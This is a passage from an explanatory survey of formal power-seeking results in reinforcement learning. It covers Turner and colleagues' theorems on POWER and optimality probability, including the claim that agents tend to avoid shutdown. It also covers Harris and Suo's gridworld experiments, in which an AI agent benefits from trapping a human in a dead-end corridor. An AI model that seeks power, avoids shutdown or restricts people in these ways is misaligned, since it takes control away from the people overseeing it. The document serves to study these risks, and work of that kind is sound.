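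In one example, Fred wants to buy a used car, and he and the seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. Fred publicly and irrevocably commits to paying no more than $5,000. The seller's best response is to accept, so Fred benefits from giving up options.

Harris replied that Fred is using a familiar strategy, giving up some of his own options to restrict somebody else's, and that whether it helps him depends on the context. He and Suo had found a similar case in their two-agent experiments, where one agent could trap the other in a dead end by standing at the entrance. The first agent preferred to keep its own options open, but still benefited from being able to set the trap. Likewise, he suggested, the option to commit oneself can be valuable even when using it isn't.

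A rough calculation, with the seller's response built into the environment, supports this. Suppose that Fred has $10,000, and that if he buys the car for $5,000 he can choose among four uses for the rest. If he pays the higher price, he has no further choices. A far-sighted Fred then has a POWER of about 0.8 after a cheap purchase and 0.5 after an expensive one. If he can't commit himself and the two prices are equally likely, his POWER beforehand is 0.65. If he can commit himself, it is at least 0.8, because he can secure the cheap purchase whenever it serves his goal. Fred's POWER therefore rises as soon as he is able to make a commitment, and actually making one doesn't raise it further, which fits Harris's reply.

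The commenter next raised the case of a finite life, in which babies have more options than adults and so, Harris agreed, more POWER. This holds almost exactly for a far-sighted agent whose moves always succeed, because its current state has nearly as much POWER as any state it can reach in a few steps. At γ = 0.99, an agent 20 steps from a position already has at least 82 per cent of that position's excess over 1/2. Beyond closing the remaining gap, the agent can gain POWER only through luck, such as winning a prize it had little chance of getting.

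The result sounds absurd because ordinary POWER assumes that babies already have skills they lack. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99, an agent with 80 turns left had a POWER of 0.72 and one with 40 turns left had 0.63. Under the variant that uses only policies the agent already knows, a newborn that acts at random has a POWER of 0.5, which is less than the adult's. That figure is too low, because the newborn will learn. If it earns 0.5 per turn until it has learned what the adult knows, the two have equal power when learning takes about 25 turns. When learning takes longer, the adult has more power, as most people would expect.

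The remaining case is a machine that is superhumanly good at making paperclips and badly suited to anything else. Most people would call it powerful, which raises the question of why POWER averages over goals the machine will never have.

Harris answered that the machine would act in two phases. It would first gather POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware, which would be just as useful to a machine that made thumbtacks or pencils. It would then use that POWER to make paperclips, and each step towards a world full of them would leave it with fewer alternatives. He proposed testing this by plotting the POWER of each state that agents pass through as they pursue their goals. If he is right, POWER should rise and then fall.

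On the three-by-three grid, when an agent crosses from one corner to the opposite one through the centre, its short-sighted POWER rises from 0.75 to 0.8 to 0.833, then falls to 0.8 and 0.75, as Harris predicts. If it goes around the outside, which takes the same number of steps, its POWER alternates between 0.75 and 0.8, starting and ending at 0.75. Four of the six shortest routes go through the centre, but reaching the goal doesn't require the agent to take one of them.

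In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani measure how much empowerment an agent loses by committing to a goal. They calculate empowerment using only mixtures of actions that achieve, on average, a required level of success at the goal. As the requirement rises, fewer mixtures qualify and empowerment can fall. They argue that keeping some empowerment in reserve is worthwhile when an agent's goals may change without warning.

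Harris's story explains why a paperclip maker might gather general-purpose power on the way to its goal. It doesn't quite answer the commenter's objection, which was about a machine that never has any general-purpose power. An agent might be able to bring about one outcome with certainty, against any resistance, and do nothing else. Its empowerment would be zero and its POWER would be 1/2, the same as for a shut-down agent. If the reward distribution contained only the goal of causing that outcome, the agent's POWER would be as high as possible, but it would then measure success at one task. POWER was built to measure flexibility, and a machine can be dangerous without much flexibility.

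## When do optimal agents head for high-POWER states?

A cell with high POWER is a good place for an agent to be before it knows its goal, but the agent may have no reason to go there once it knows. In the three-cell corridor, the middle cell has the most POWER, but an agent there should stay only if that cell has the highest of the three rewards, which is true for a third of goals. For the other two thirds, it should move to an end cell, which has less POWER.

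Showing that a state has high POWER does not show that most goals make it optimal to go there. The instrumental convergence thesis includes both claims, as Thorstad notes in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Turner and colleagues define a term for each. An action *seeks more POWER* than an alternative if the states it leads to have more POWER on average. The *optimality probability* of an action is the share of reward functions, weighted by the reward distribution D, for which the action is optimal.

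An action seeks POWER only relative to another action in the same state and at the same discount factor, so an agent can seek POWER at one step and give it up at the next. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives the example of a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. The clown seeks POWER by stealing the money and gives it up by burning it. Most optimal agents also give up POWER eventually, much as people earn money in order to spend it.

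### One outcome against two

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A leads to a final state, where the agent stays forever. Action B leads to a junction, where the agent chooses between two other final states. For a very far-sighted agent, POWER is 1/2 after A and 2/3 after B, so B leads to more POWER. B is also optimal for 2/3 of reward functions, because each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward and two of them lie beyond B.

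With a shorter horizon, the agent gives more weight to the step it spends at the junction, where the average reward is only 1/2. Its average reward from B is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, which simplifies to 1/2 + γ/6. The reward for A is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any number x in that range is x. The share of goals for which B is optimal therefore equals the average reward from B. This share is close to 1/2 for a very short-sighted agent, 0.583 at γ = 0.5, and close to 2/3 for a very far-sighted one.

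The same counting applies to noughts and crosses against an opponent with fixed replies. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* shows a position in which five moves end the game and one move keeps five other final outcomes open. If each of these ten outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, prolonging the game is best for a far-sighted agent under half of all goals, while each game-ending move is best under only a tenth.

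### When more POWER is a detour

The two measures agree at this fork, but they can disagree. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action that leads to less POWER is optimal for two thirds of goals.

A one-way corridor of three cells produces the same numbers. From outside, the agent can enter at the first cell or the second. Once inside, it can stay where it is or move one cell forward. An agent that enters at the first cell can settle in any of the three, so its POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. If it enters at the second cell, it can settle in only two, and its POWER approaches 2/3. But entering at the first cell is best only when that cell has the highest reward. For the other two thirds of goals, the second or third cell is best, and entering at the first wastes a step.

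POWER depends on how much reward an agent can gain or lose, while optimality probability depends only on how often each action is best. An agent that enters at the first cell when another cell is best loses a little reward on one step. An agent that enters at the second cell when the first is best can never go back, and it loses an average of 1/4 per step from then on. Turner and colleagues describe optimality probability as measuring something like the median optimal value, whereas POWER depends on the mean.

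The shape of the reward distribution can also make the two measures differ. Suppose each reward is the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so that high rewards are common and very low ones are rare. A certain final state and a coin toss between two others then both have a POWER of 2/3, the mean reward, but the certain state is better for 53 per cent of goals. The coin toss is worth the average of two rewards, which is less likely to be very high than a single reward because one low reward pulls it down.

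### Options as lists of visits

To prove when the action that leads to more POWER is also more likely to be optimal, Turner and colleagues represent each policy the agent could follow as a *state visit distribution*, a list with one entry per state. Each entry is the expected number of steps the agent will spend in that state, with later steps discounted by γ.

At γ = 0.9, the numbers in each list add up to 10. If the agent takes A at the fork, its list has 1 for the fork and 9 for A's final state. If it takes B, the list has 1 for the fork, 0.9 for the junction and 8.1 for whichever final state it chooses. A policy's value is the sum of the numbers in its list, each multiplied by that state's reward. In any state, the agent has a set of lists to choose from, and an optimal agent picks the one with the highest value.

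The theory handles chance with the same method. If the choice at the junction has a slip probability of 0.2, the agent reaches the final state it chose 90 per cent of the time, so the 8.1 becomes 7.29 for that state and 0.81 for the other.

Some lists are never the only best choice, whatever the reward function, so the theorems can ignore them. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two cells never does better over the long run by alternating between them than by staying in the better one. The remaining lists are called *non-dominated*.

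The theorems compare two sets of options based on whether one *contains a copy* of the other. It does if there is a way of swapping states in pairs, leaving any others alone, that turns every list in the smaller set into a list in the larger one. The numbers have to match exactly. At γ = 0.9, B's options don't contain a copy of A's, because A's list contains a 9 and neither of B's does. They do if a passage cell is added between the fork and A's final state. A's list then has 0.9 for the passage and 8.1 for the final state, and it becomes one of B's lists when the passage is swapped with B's junction and A's final state is swapped with either of B's final states.

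### Why swapping rewards gives a majority

For any reward function under which A is better than B, giving each state the reward of the state it was swapped with makes B better. B then includes an option worth as much as A was before. A is now worth only as much as its copy in B was before, which was less than A's original value.

Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions can't become the same one after a swap. Each reward function that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours B, so at least as many reward functions favour B as favour A.

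Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the majority grows with the number of copies. If B's options contain n copies of A's, each reward function that favours A has n partners that favour B. Ignoring ties, at most 1 in n + 1 reward functions therefore favours A. For example, suppose A leads to one final state and B leads to two others. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. A is better in the two where its final state gets the 10, and B is better in the other four.

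Turner and colleagues use this argument to give "most" a technical meaning. The *orbit* of a reward distribution is the set of all versions of it produced by relabelling the states. B is at least as good as A for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour B as favour A. This definition counts all versions equally, even though a designer may be much more likely to write down some than others.

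When rewards are independent and every state's reward has the same distribution, relabelling the states leaves the overall reward distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so the comparison must hold for it. Early versions of the theorems covered only this case. The latest version applies to far more distributions, including one that contains just a single goal.

### The exact conditions

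According to one theorem, state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ if the options from s contain a copy of the non-dominated options from s′. This holds for most reward distributions with bounded rewards and at every γ.

A related theorem compares two actions, A and B, in the same state. It assumes that the options that begin with B contain a copy of those that begin with A. Two conclusions follow, each with its own extra condition:

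- B leads to at least as much POWER as A for most bounded reward distributions, if the agent can never return to the present state after taking A.
- B is at least as likely as A to be optimal for most reward distributions, if the agent can reach the states that lie beyond A and B only by taking one of those two actions in the present state, or an action with identical transition probabilities.

In each of these results, the opposite claim fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 if the side with more options has a non-dominated option left over after the copying. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase right away strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so they expect optimal policies to tend to avoid breaking it.

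The one-way corridor meets the condition about reaching states, because the agent can reach the cells only through the two entrances. But it fails the copy requirement. Turning the options from the second entrance into options from the first would mean swapping the second cell with both the first and the third, and it can be swapped with only one of them.

The requirement that the lists match number by number is strict, as the missing passage cell showed. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result that applies more widely, for agents that care only about their average reward per step over an endless future. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so such an agent compares only the long-run patterns of behaviour it could end up in.

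The theorem compares two sets of these patterns, both available from the agent's current state. It applies when the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one and no pattern in either set shares a state with a non-dominated pattern outside the two sets. For most reward distributions, the larger set is then at least as likely as the smaller one to contain a best pattern. The reverse isn't true if the larger set has a non-dominated pattern outside the copy.

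An agent that could settle in any of three or more states therefore tends not to settle in any particular one, though it may still pass through it. For example, a robot that could stand still anywhere in a room is unlikely to stop for good in the exact centre, but it may well cross the centre on its way somewhere else. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it for a better state. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown when the model represents it as a single final state. For the same reason, they tend to avoid a ghost in Pac-Man that would end the game immediately, even though most of the reward functions are nothing like the game's real score.

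In an ordinary gridworld where every move succeeds and can be undone, the same long-run patterns are available from every cell. The theorem about long-run patterns then gives no reason to prefer one direction to another. These results therefore don't imply that agents will gather in the centre, even though it has more POWER than the edges at any horizon short of the limit. The theorem matters most where an irreversible choice leads to separate sets of long-run patterns. If the set available after one action contains a copy of the set available after another, the first action tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal on average. Turner and colleagues left it to future research to connect this average criterion to optimal behaviour at values of γ just below 1.

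What counts as a fork also depends on what the agent can already do. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* points out that someone who wants to reach a random place on Earth quickly should usually first drive to the nearest airport, unless they own a private jet that can take off from anywhere. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts resources, information and better cognition as ways for an agent to increase its power. To apply the theorems to any of these, a researcher would have to show that acquiring it gives the agent a set of options that contains a copy of the options it would have otherwise.

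### How slips weaken the tendency

Go back to the fork with one final state beyond A and two beyond B, and let the choice at the junction slip with probability ε. A slip picks one of the two final states at random, so the agent reaches the one it wanted with probability 1 − ε/2. If the agent is very far-sighted, there are three equally likely cases:

- A's final state has the highest of the three rewards, so A is optimal.
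- It has the lowest reward, so B is optimal even if the choice is completely random.
- It has the middle reward. On average, the agent's reward from B then lies a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the way from the lowest reward to the highest. A's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between them, so B is optimal with probability 1 − ε/2.

Adding these up, the share of goals for which B is optimal is

1/3 + (1/3) × (1 − ε/2) = 2/3 − ε/6

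The share falls from 2/3 without slips to 0.6 at ε = 0.4 and 1/2 at ε = 1, where the agent has no control over the outcome. If B led at random to one of a thousand final states, the share would still be 1/2, but it would be 1000/1001 if the agent could choose among them. Extra outcomes therefore strengthen the tendency towards B only when the agent can choose between them.

The theorems can't produce the formula 2/3 − ε/6, because their conditions fail whenever ε is above zero. In A's long-run pattern, the agent spends all its time in one state, but each of B's patterns now divides the expected time between two states, so swapping labels can't turn A's pattern into one of B's.

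The majority can reverse for particular goals, so this is more than a gap in the proof. Suppose the rewards are 10, 9 and 0. Without slips, B is better in four of the six arrangements. When ε is above 0.2, getting 9 for certain is better than trying for 10 and risking 0, so A is better in four of the six. With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, B remains better in four of the six even when the choice is a coin toss. Averaging over uniform rewards combines both kinds of goal and gives the formula.

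The theorems can still apply when there is noise. Suppose one door leads to a closed room and another leads to a hallway with two closed rooms. All three rooms have the same layout and slip probability, and the agent can choose between the two hallway rooms without slipping. The hallway side then contains two exact copies of the other side, noise included, so an agent that maximises its average reward should take the hallway for 2/3 of goals. This is true even at ε = 1, when the agent has no control once it is inside a room, because it can still choose which room to enter.

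Unequal noise breaks the match, as in the earlier example of two rooms with slip probabilities of 0.10 and 0.11, but a difference that small has little effect under uniform rewards. If two branches have those slip probabilities and each offers a choice between two final states, the less slippery branch is optimal for about 50.25 per cent of goals, compared with 50 per cent when the probabilities are equal. Turner and colleagues suggested extending the theory to "almost similar" sets, but did not prove how large the effect of a given mismatch could be.

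With a larger difference, the branch with higher POWER can have the lower optimality probability. Suppose one branch offers a choice between two final states without slips, and the other offers a choice among three with slip probability ε. For a very far-sighted agent, the two-state branch has a POWER of 0.667.

| Slip probability in the three-state branch | POWER of the three-state branch | Share of goals for which it is optimal |
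|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.700 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 49% |
| 0.4 | 0.650 | 45% |

The three-state branch has more POWER until ε reaches 1/3, but it is optimal for most goals only until about 0.26. Between these values, the POWER-seeking action is optimal for a minority of goals, even though rewards are uniform and the two branches share no final states. The extra option greatly benefits the agents that want it, which keeps the average high, while slips make the branch slightly worse for many others.

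### Goals about whole histories

The swapping argument doesn't require an MDP. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to any finite set of options in which each option gives a probability to every possible outcome. An outcome can be a state, an object the agent receives, or everything that happens from beginning to end. The strength of the tendency depends heavily on which kind of outcome the goals are defined over.

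Suppose an agent controls a lamp and watches it through a camera for ten steps. At the first step, it can either unplug the lamp for good or switch it on. If the lamp is still plugged in, the agent can set it to on or off at each of the nine remaining steps. The camera could record only one history if the agent unplugs the lamp, and any of 2⁹ = 512 histories if it doesn't.

If a goal can give any score to any history, swapping the "no power" history with each of the others gives 512 copies. For every such goal, keeping the power on is at least as good as unplugging the lamp in at least 512 of every 513 relabellings. If rewards instead depend on the lamp's state, and the agent cares only about the distant future, the lamp can settle in only three states: on, off and without power. Keeping the power on is then optimal for only 2/3 of goals. Scoring histories by adding up rewards for states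 leaves far less room to treat one history differently from another.

Suppose goals can depend on the agent's button presses as well as on what the camera shows. After unplugging the lamp, the agent can still press either button at each of the nine remaining steps, although nothing happens, so unplugging the lamp and keeping it on each lead to 512 possible histories. Goals that favour unplugging the lamp can be paired one-to-one with goals that favour keeping it on, so neither action is optimal more often. If every history has an independent random score, the best sequence of presses looks random too.

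Scuff marks caused this same problem for POWER. When goals can depend on every trace an agent leaves, losing control over the lamp doesn't reduce the number of things the agent can bring about. Agents tend to keep their options open only if their goals ignore some differences, such as which useless buttons they pressed.

Turner and Tadepalli's central counting theorem doesn't require a finite environment, but they write that they don't yet see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

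### Agents that don't optimise

The same paper also drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It treats a decision-maker as a rule that takes in some parameter, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. The rule is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if relabelling the parameter can turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B. To get a majority of n to one, the rule needs n relabellings that meet three conditions:

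- Each relabelling turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new settings are still within the range of parameters under consideration.
- Different relabellings never produce the same new setting, even when they start from different settings.

Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The proof is the same counting argument as before, but without using rewards or optimal policies.

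Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man in which the game ends with death, a cherry or an apple. They assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in all six possible arrangements and compare decision rules. The table shows the probability of survival when death is worth 10, 5 or 0, and each column covers two of the six arrangements.

| Decision rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
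|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most valuable outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the least valuable outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose randomly, strongly favouring higher values | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Choose randomly among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Choose randomly among all outcomes | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible survives in four of the six arrangements, because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die. Turner and Tadepalli state that the rules in the first four rows all favour survival in two thirds of the arrangements. But their figures for the fourth rule, *satisficing*, show it favouring survival in only a third, with ties in the rest. The theorem still holds because ties don't count for either side, but a satisficer's tendency to survive is weaker.

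The result holds for any rule that chooses between options using only their expected values. As before, B's options must contain n copies of A's, and the swaps must leave the full set of available options unchanged. Such rules include drawing several options at random and taking the best, and picking at random from the top tenth. The result doesn't cover an agent that always chooses death regardless of its parameter, since no relabelling changes what that agent does.

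Retargetability leads to power-seeking only if the agent's decision rule responds to later outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five actions. Suppose every action except climbing down a ladder would be fatal. A retargetable rule that assigns rewards to the first action alone, and picks the action with the highest reward, dies under four fifths of the ways of reassigning the rewards among the actions. If the rule is still retargetable but maximises a reward for what the player sees a thousand steps later, it chooses the ladder for most reward functions, because surviving leads to far more possible screens than dying does.

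The decision-maker must also be able to reach the other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, a learning algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the game's first room. Rearranging the rewards for treasure in other rooms can't make it leave, because it never finds that treasure while learning. They expect Go-Explore, which solved the game by exploring much more thoroughly, to be far easier to redirect. Their analysis of the game is partly informal, and they didn't train either algorithm on rearranged rewards to test this.

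## What changes when a second agent shares the gridworld?

A single agent's POWER is based on its optimal value, which is a definite number even when several policies achieve it. When two agents share a grid, how well one can do depends on what the other does. The usual approach is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own, but there can be several equilibria. Suppose two agents meet at a narrow doorway. Whoever goes through first gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0.5, but both get nothing if they both go or both wait. A given agent's value is 1 in the equilibrium where it goes first and 0.5 in the one where it waits, so its POWER is not uniquely defined.

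In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, avoided this problem by fixing everyone's strategy in advance. A player's POWER is then the most it could expect to get if it alone could change its strategy, averaged over its possible goals. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins a point if they differ. If both always show heads, one player wins every time and the other could win every time by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can get more than 1/2 on average, so the total is 1.

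Stavrianos proved that when the players' rewards always add up to the same amount, their total POWER is at least that amount, and equals it only at an equilibrium. POWER therefore becomes scarcer as players stop making mistakes that others could exploit. A follow-up from the same year, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats these games as one extreme and games with identical rewards as the other. It predicts that between these extremes, the scarcity of POWER depends on how closely the players' goals align.

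In these games every player chooses only once, whereas agents in a gridworld keep moving. Harris and Suo wanted a definition that covers many moves, and they avoided equilibria by letting the agents learn in turn. They call one agent the human and the other the AI:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random, with equal chances for all its available actions.
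3. Freeze the human's policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Calculate how much each agent gets from every starting position when both follow these policies.
5. Repeat with new reward functions and average the results.

The human represents people who learned to live in the world before powerful AI existed. The AI represents a system that learns so much faster than people that their behavior appears fixed. Only one agent learns in each learning step, so each step is an ordinary MDP with a definite optimal value.

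The human's POWER is

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

where V_H is the value of the human's frozen policy once the AI has optimised against it. Replacing H with A gives the AI's POWER. Only the AI's policy is sure to be optimal in the final environment, so the human's POWER no longer measures the best it could do. The formula in the main text of Harris and Suo's posts subtracts the AI's reward from the human's value, but their technical appendix has the correct version. The slip doesn't change the expected result in their experiments, because both agents' rewards average 1/2.

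### Nine cells and 81 joint states

With two agents on the three-by-three grid, each state includes both positions, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The agents move at the same time and may occupy the same cell.

Harris and Suo first gave both agents the same reward function, so the agents always receive the same reward and have identical POWER in every joint state. The human benefits more from the AI having room to move than from having room itself. The human's POWER is 0.9206 when it is in a corner and the AI is in the centre, and 0.9139 when they trade places. This makes sense because the AI has learned how the human moves, while the human has prepared only for a partner that moves at random.

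They then drew the two reward functions independently. The human now had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The AI also had more POWER in the centre, but the human's position hardly affected the AI's POWER. Across the 81 joint states, the two agents' POWER had a correlation of about −0.5, so states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and Suo call this conflict between agents with unrelated final goals *instrumental misalignment by default*.

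To see how much the agents' rewards must agree before their POWER stops conflicting, Harris and Suo gave the agents identical reward functions with probability β and independent ones otherwise, which makes the correlation between their rewards β. The correlation between their POWER reached zero at a β of about 0.2, where the agents have exactly the same goal in about a fifth of the draws and unrelated goals in the rest. Agents whose goals always overlap slightly may have a different threshold, and Harris and Suo warn that the curve depends strongly on how the goals are mixed. They also warn against using a correlation to measure alignment outside toy examples. A human's and an AI's rewards could be highly correlated overall even if the AI's favourite states were among the worst for the human.

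### Where the negative correlation comes from

The agents' interests conflict even though they can walk straight through each other, because each agent's reward function gives a separate random number to each of the 81 joint states, not to each of the nine cells. As Harris and Suo point out in a footnote, the human faces a completely different set of rewards whenever the AI moves. The agents' goals are independent only in the sense that neither goal gives any information about the other, and each agent still cares a great deal about where the other is.

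When the human is very short-sighted, its POWER can be calculated by hand. The human learned to expect a random partner, so it judges each move by the average of its rewards over all the cells the AI might enter. If the AI has many possible next cells, these averages are all close to 1/2, and the human gains little by choosing between them. If the human and the AI each have two moves, this is the earlier choice between two coin tosses, and the human's POWER is 37/60, or about 0.617. If the AI could only stay where it was, the human's POWER would be 2/3.

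The same calculation for the three-by-three grid gives the following values for the human's POWER as γ approaches 0. They follow from the definition and don't come from the experiments.

| Human's cell | AI in a corner | AI at an edge | AI in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| Edge | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.633 |
| Centre | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.650 |

The AI's POWER is 0.75 in a corner, 0.8 at an edge and 0.833 in the centre, wherever the human is. It knows the human's frozen policy, so it can predict the human's next cell and choose its own best move accordingly. Over all 81 joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is −0.61, not far from what Harris and Suo found by sampling.

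This result depends on the assumption that each agent's reward can vary with the other agent's position. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, the agents would have no effect on each other, and each would have the same POWER as a single agent in that cell. Every human position occurs equally often with every AI position, so the correlation would then be exactly zero at any planning horizon.

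For a very short-sighted human, the correlation would also be zero if the rewards stayed joint but the human knew how the AI would respond to each of its moves. With n moves, the human could then choose between n definite rewards, so its POWER would be n ÷ (n + 1) wherever the AI was. At this horizon, misalignment by default therefore requires that the human both cares where the AI is and can't anticipate the AI's moves.

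The experiment builds in both assumptions, so it can't show that agents with unrelated goals come into conflict without them. The assumptions are somewhat plausible for people and powerful AI, since people care what machines do to the world around them and might well fail to predict a system much more capable than they are.

A negative correlation also doesn't mean that both agents would try to restrict each other. In the table, the human would like the AI to stay in a corner and the AI would rather be in the centre, but the AI gains nothing by moving the human. Conversely, agents can compete over particular things even when their POWER is positively correlated. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, who benefit from building together but can't both mine the same block of gold.

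### How another agent differs from noise

While the human is learning, the AI's random moves are noise because they change the joint state in ways the human can't control. Later the AI makes the same kinds of moves on purpose, and their effect on the human depends on how the two agents' goals are related.

Suppose the human can't leave its cell, while the AI can choose between two cells. Both agents are very short-sighted, and their rewards depend on both agents' positions. Because the human has no control, its POWER is 1/2 when the AI moves at random. An AI with the same goal picks the cell the human prefers, which raises the human's POWER to 2/3, while an AI with exactly the opposite goal picks the other cell, which lowers it to 1/3. If the AI had n cells to choose from, the human's POWER would be n ÷ (n + 1) when their goals match and 1 ÷ (n + 1) when they are opposite.

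The minimum of 1/2 for a single agent therefore no longer applies, because an opposing AI can deliberately choose bad outcomes for the human.

Over a single step, an AI with an independent goal is no worse for the human than a random one, because its choices are unrelated to what the human wants. The trapped human's POWER is 1/2, just as it is under noise, and the other values in the table above are also unchanged. Over a longer horizon, the AI can use its knowledge of the human's policy. That policy specifies an action for every joint state, so the AI can influence where the human goes next by changing its own position. It can also stay in one place indefinitely, which a random walker almost never does and the human hasn't learned to expect.

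### The maze and the blocked corridor

Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with independent goals in the 31-cell maze from their single-agent work, where two agents have 961 joint states. They then barred the agents from sharing a cell, which left 930 joint states. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| Discount factor | Sharing a cell allowed | Sharing a cell forbidden |
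|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding overlap made the short-sighted agents less misaligned and the far-sighted agents more so.

For short-sighted agents, the rule against overlap mainly makes neighbours block each other's moves. Harris and Suo compare two positions for the AI while the human stays in the same cell. When overlap is allowed, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI in the corridor cell beside it and 0.653 with the AI at a junction elsewhere. This fits the hand calculation, which gives 0.673 and 0.649 for a very short-sighted human at a three-way junction. When overlap is forbidden, the nearby AI blocks one of the human's moves, and the values change to 0.640 and 0.651. The human is then better off with the AI at the junction, even though the AI has more moves there. The AI also loses POWER when the human is next to it, so both agents benefit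 from keeping apart, and this shared interest offsets some of their disagreement.

Far-sighted agents have more to gain or lose from blocking. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and an AI at the entrance can stop the human from leaving. Harris and Suo show that when the AI is two steps from the blocking position, the human's POWER is much lower in the two cells where the AI could trap it, and the AI's POWER is highest when the human is in those cells.

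The AI's rewards depend on both agents' positions, but it normally controls only its own. Blocking the corridor lets it restrict the human's position too, so it can prevent the human from ending joint states that give it high reward. The AI can therefore benefit from trapping the human even if it doesn't value that for its own sake. It can also leave the human free whenever that suits its goal better. An AI whose rewards depended only on its own cell would have less reason to block anyone, although it might still benefit from keeping the human out of its way.

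Harris and Suo noticed the blocking option only when γ was above roughly 0.9, and were surprised by how abruptly it appeared. A simple example produces a similar threshold. Suppose that, compared with its best alternative, the AI gets 0.3 less reward on each of the four steps it takes to get into position to block, then 0.1 more on every step after that. In the weighted average of future rewards, the first four steps have a total weight of 1 − γ⁴ and the rest have a weight of γ⁴. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if 0.1 × γ⁴ is greater than 0.3 × (1 − γ⁴), which requires γ to be above about 0.93.

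Each goal has its own threshold, so the average over goals could rise more gradually than the AI's behaviour changes under any one goal. Harris and Suo describe the abrupt change as an anecdotal observation and don't show the data. They list such changes at long horizons as a subject for further research.

They attribute the fall in the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45 to the blocking option. The plots support this, since the AI's highest POWER values all occur in the few states where it can trap the human. But the rule against overlap affects the whole maze, and they don't report the correlation without the blocking states. Calculating it that way, or in a maze where the corridor has a second exit, would show how much of the change comes from blocking.

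### Limits of the experiments

Freezing the human's policy is the most restrictive part of the design. The human's POWER could be low because its position is bad or because its policy no longer suits the environment. To separate these causes, a researcher could let the human relearn against the AI's final policy and measure how much POWER it regains. The AI might then adapt in turn, and continuing this process would bring back the problem of multiple equilibria.

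In reply to readers, Harris accepted that the model suits the extreme case of a dominant AI better than the period before it. It is of little use for chess between equal opponents, because one player would have to learn and then stop changing its policy before the other began. Harris also said that the model doesn't cover what agents do when they know little about each other. One reader had suggested that two agents with identical goals might still fight over resources if neither knew what the other wanted. This can't happen in the model, because the AI optimises with full knowledge of the relevant parts of the human's policy.

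In all the reported two-agent results, the AI starts with a random policy that chooses each action with equal probability. In early tests, Harris and Suo found that changing this starting policy affected the results fairly strongly. A human that had learned alongside a predictable AI was usually easier to exploit later than a human that had learned alongside a random AI. They don't show these data either, so the published correlations may not hold for other starting policies.

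Harris and Suo describe their work as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They ran hundreds of experiments but had room to report only a handful in detail. They believe misalignment by default is robust, but say they could be wrong and that it would be good news if they were. They note that real rewards are often sparse, with a few very large values, unlike the uniform rewards in their grids.

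Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Rerunning the experiments with POWERplay from Gladstone AI would reveal mistakes in the original runs, but it wouldn't test the definitions and assumptions, because the software uses the same ones. An experiment in which each agent cares mostly about its own cell and only slightly about the other's would be more informative, because it would show how quickly the negative correlation grows as the agents start to care about each other's positions.

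Heitzig and Potham designed a robot that, like the AI in the gridworld, predicts human behaviour before choosing its own policy. Their robot uses the prediction to increase people's power, whereas the gridworld AI uses it only to pursue its own rewards.

In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis study teams of agents that share a task. Training such a team only for reward can give one member so much power that its failure or hostility would ruin the result for everyone. Li and Dennis therefore have each agent balance the task reward against a penalty for concentrated power.

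This penalty makes an agent's payoff depend directly on the agents' strategies, so the standard proof that an equilibrium exists no longer works. Li and Dennis instead construct a modified game with adversarial players, whose ordinary equilibria correspond to the equilibria of the penalized game. They prove that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium, whatever the strength of the penalty. There may be more than one, so the theorem doesn't provide the single value for each position that Harris and Suo obtained by holding the human's policy fixed.

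## What do these results say about trained AI systems?

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems about optimal policies and expected later work to extend them to the policies that trained systems learn. They made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. Making a prediction about a trained system from a gridworld requires at least five premises, and the POWER results contribute something different to each.

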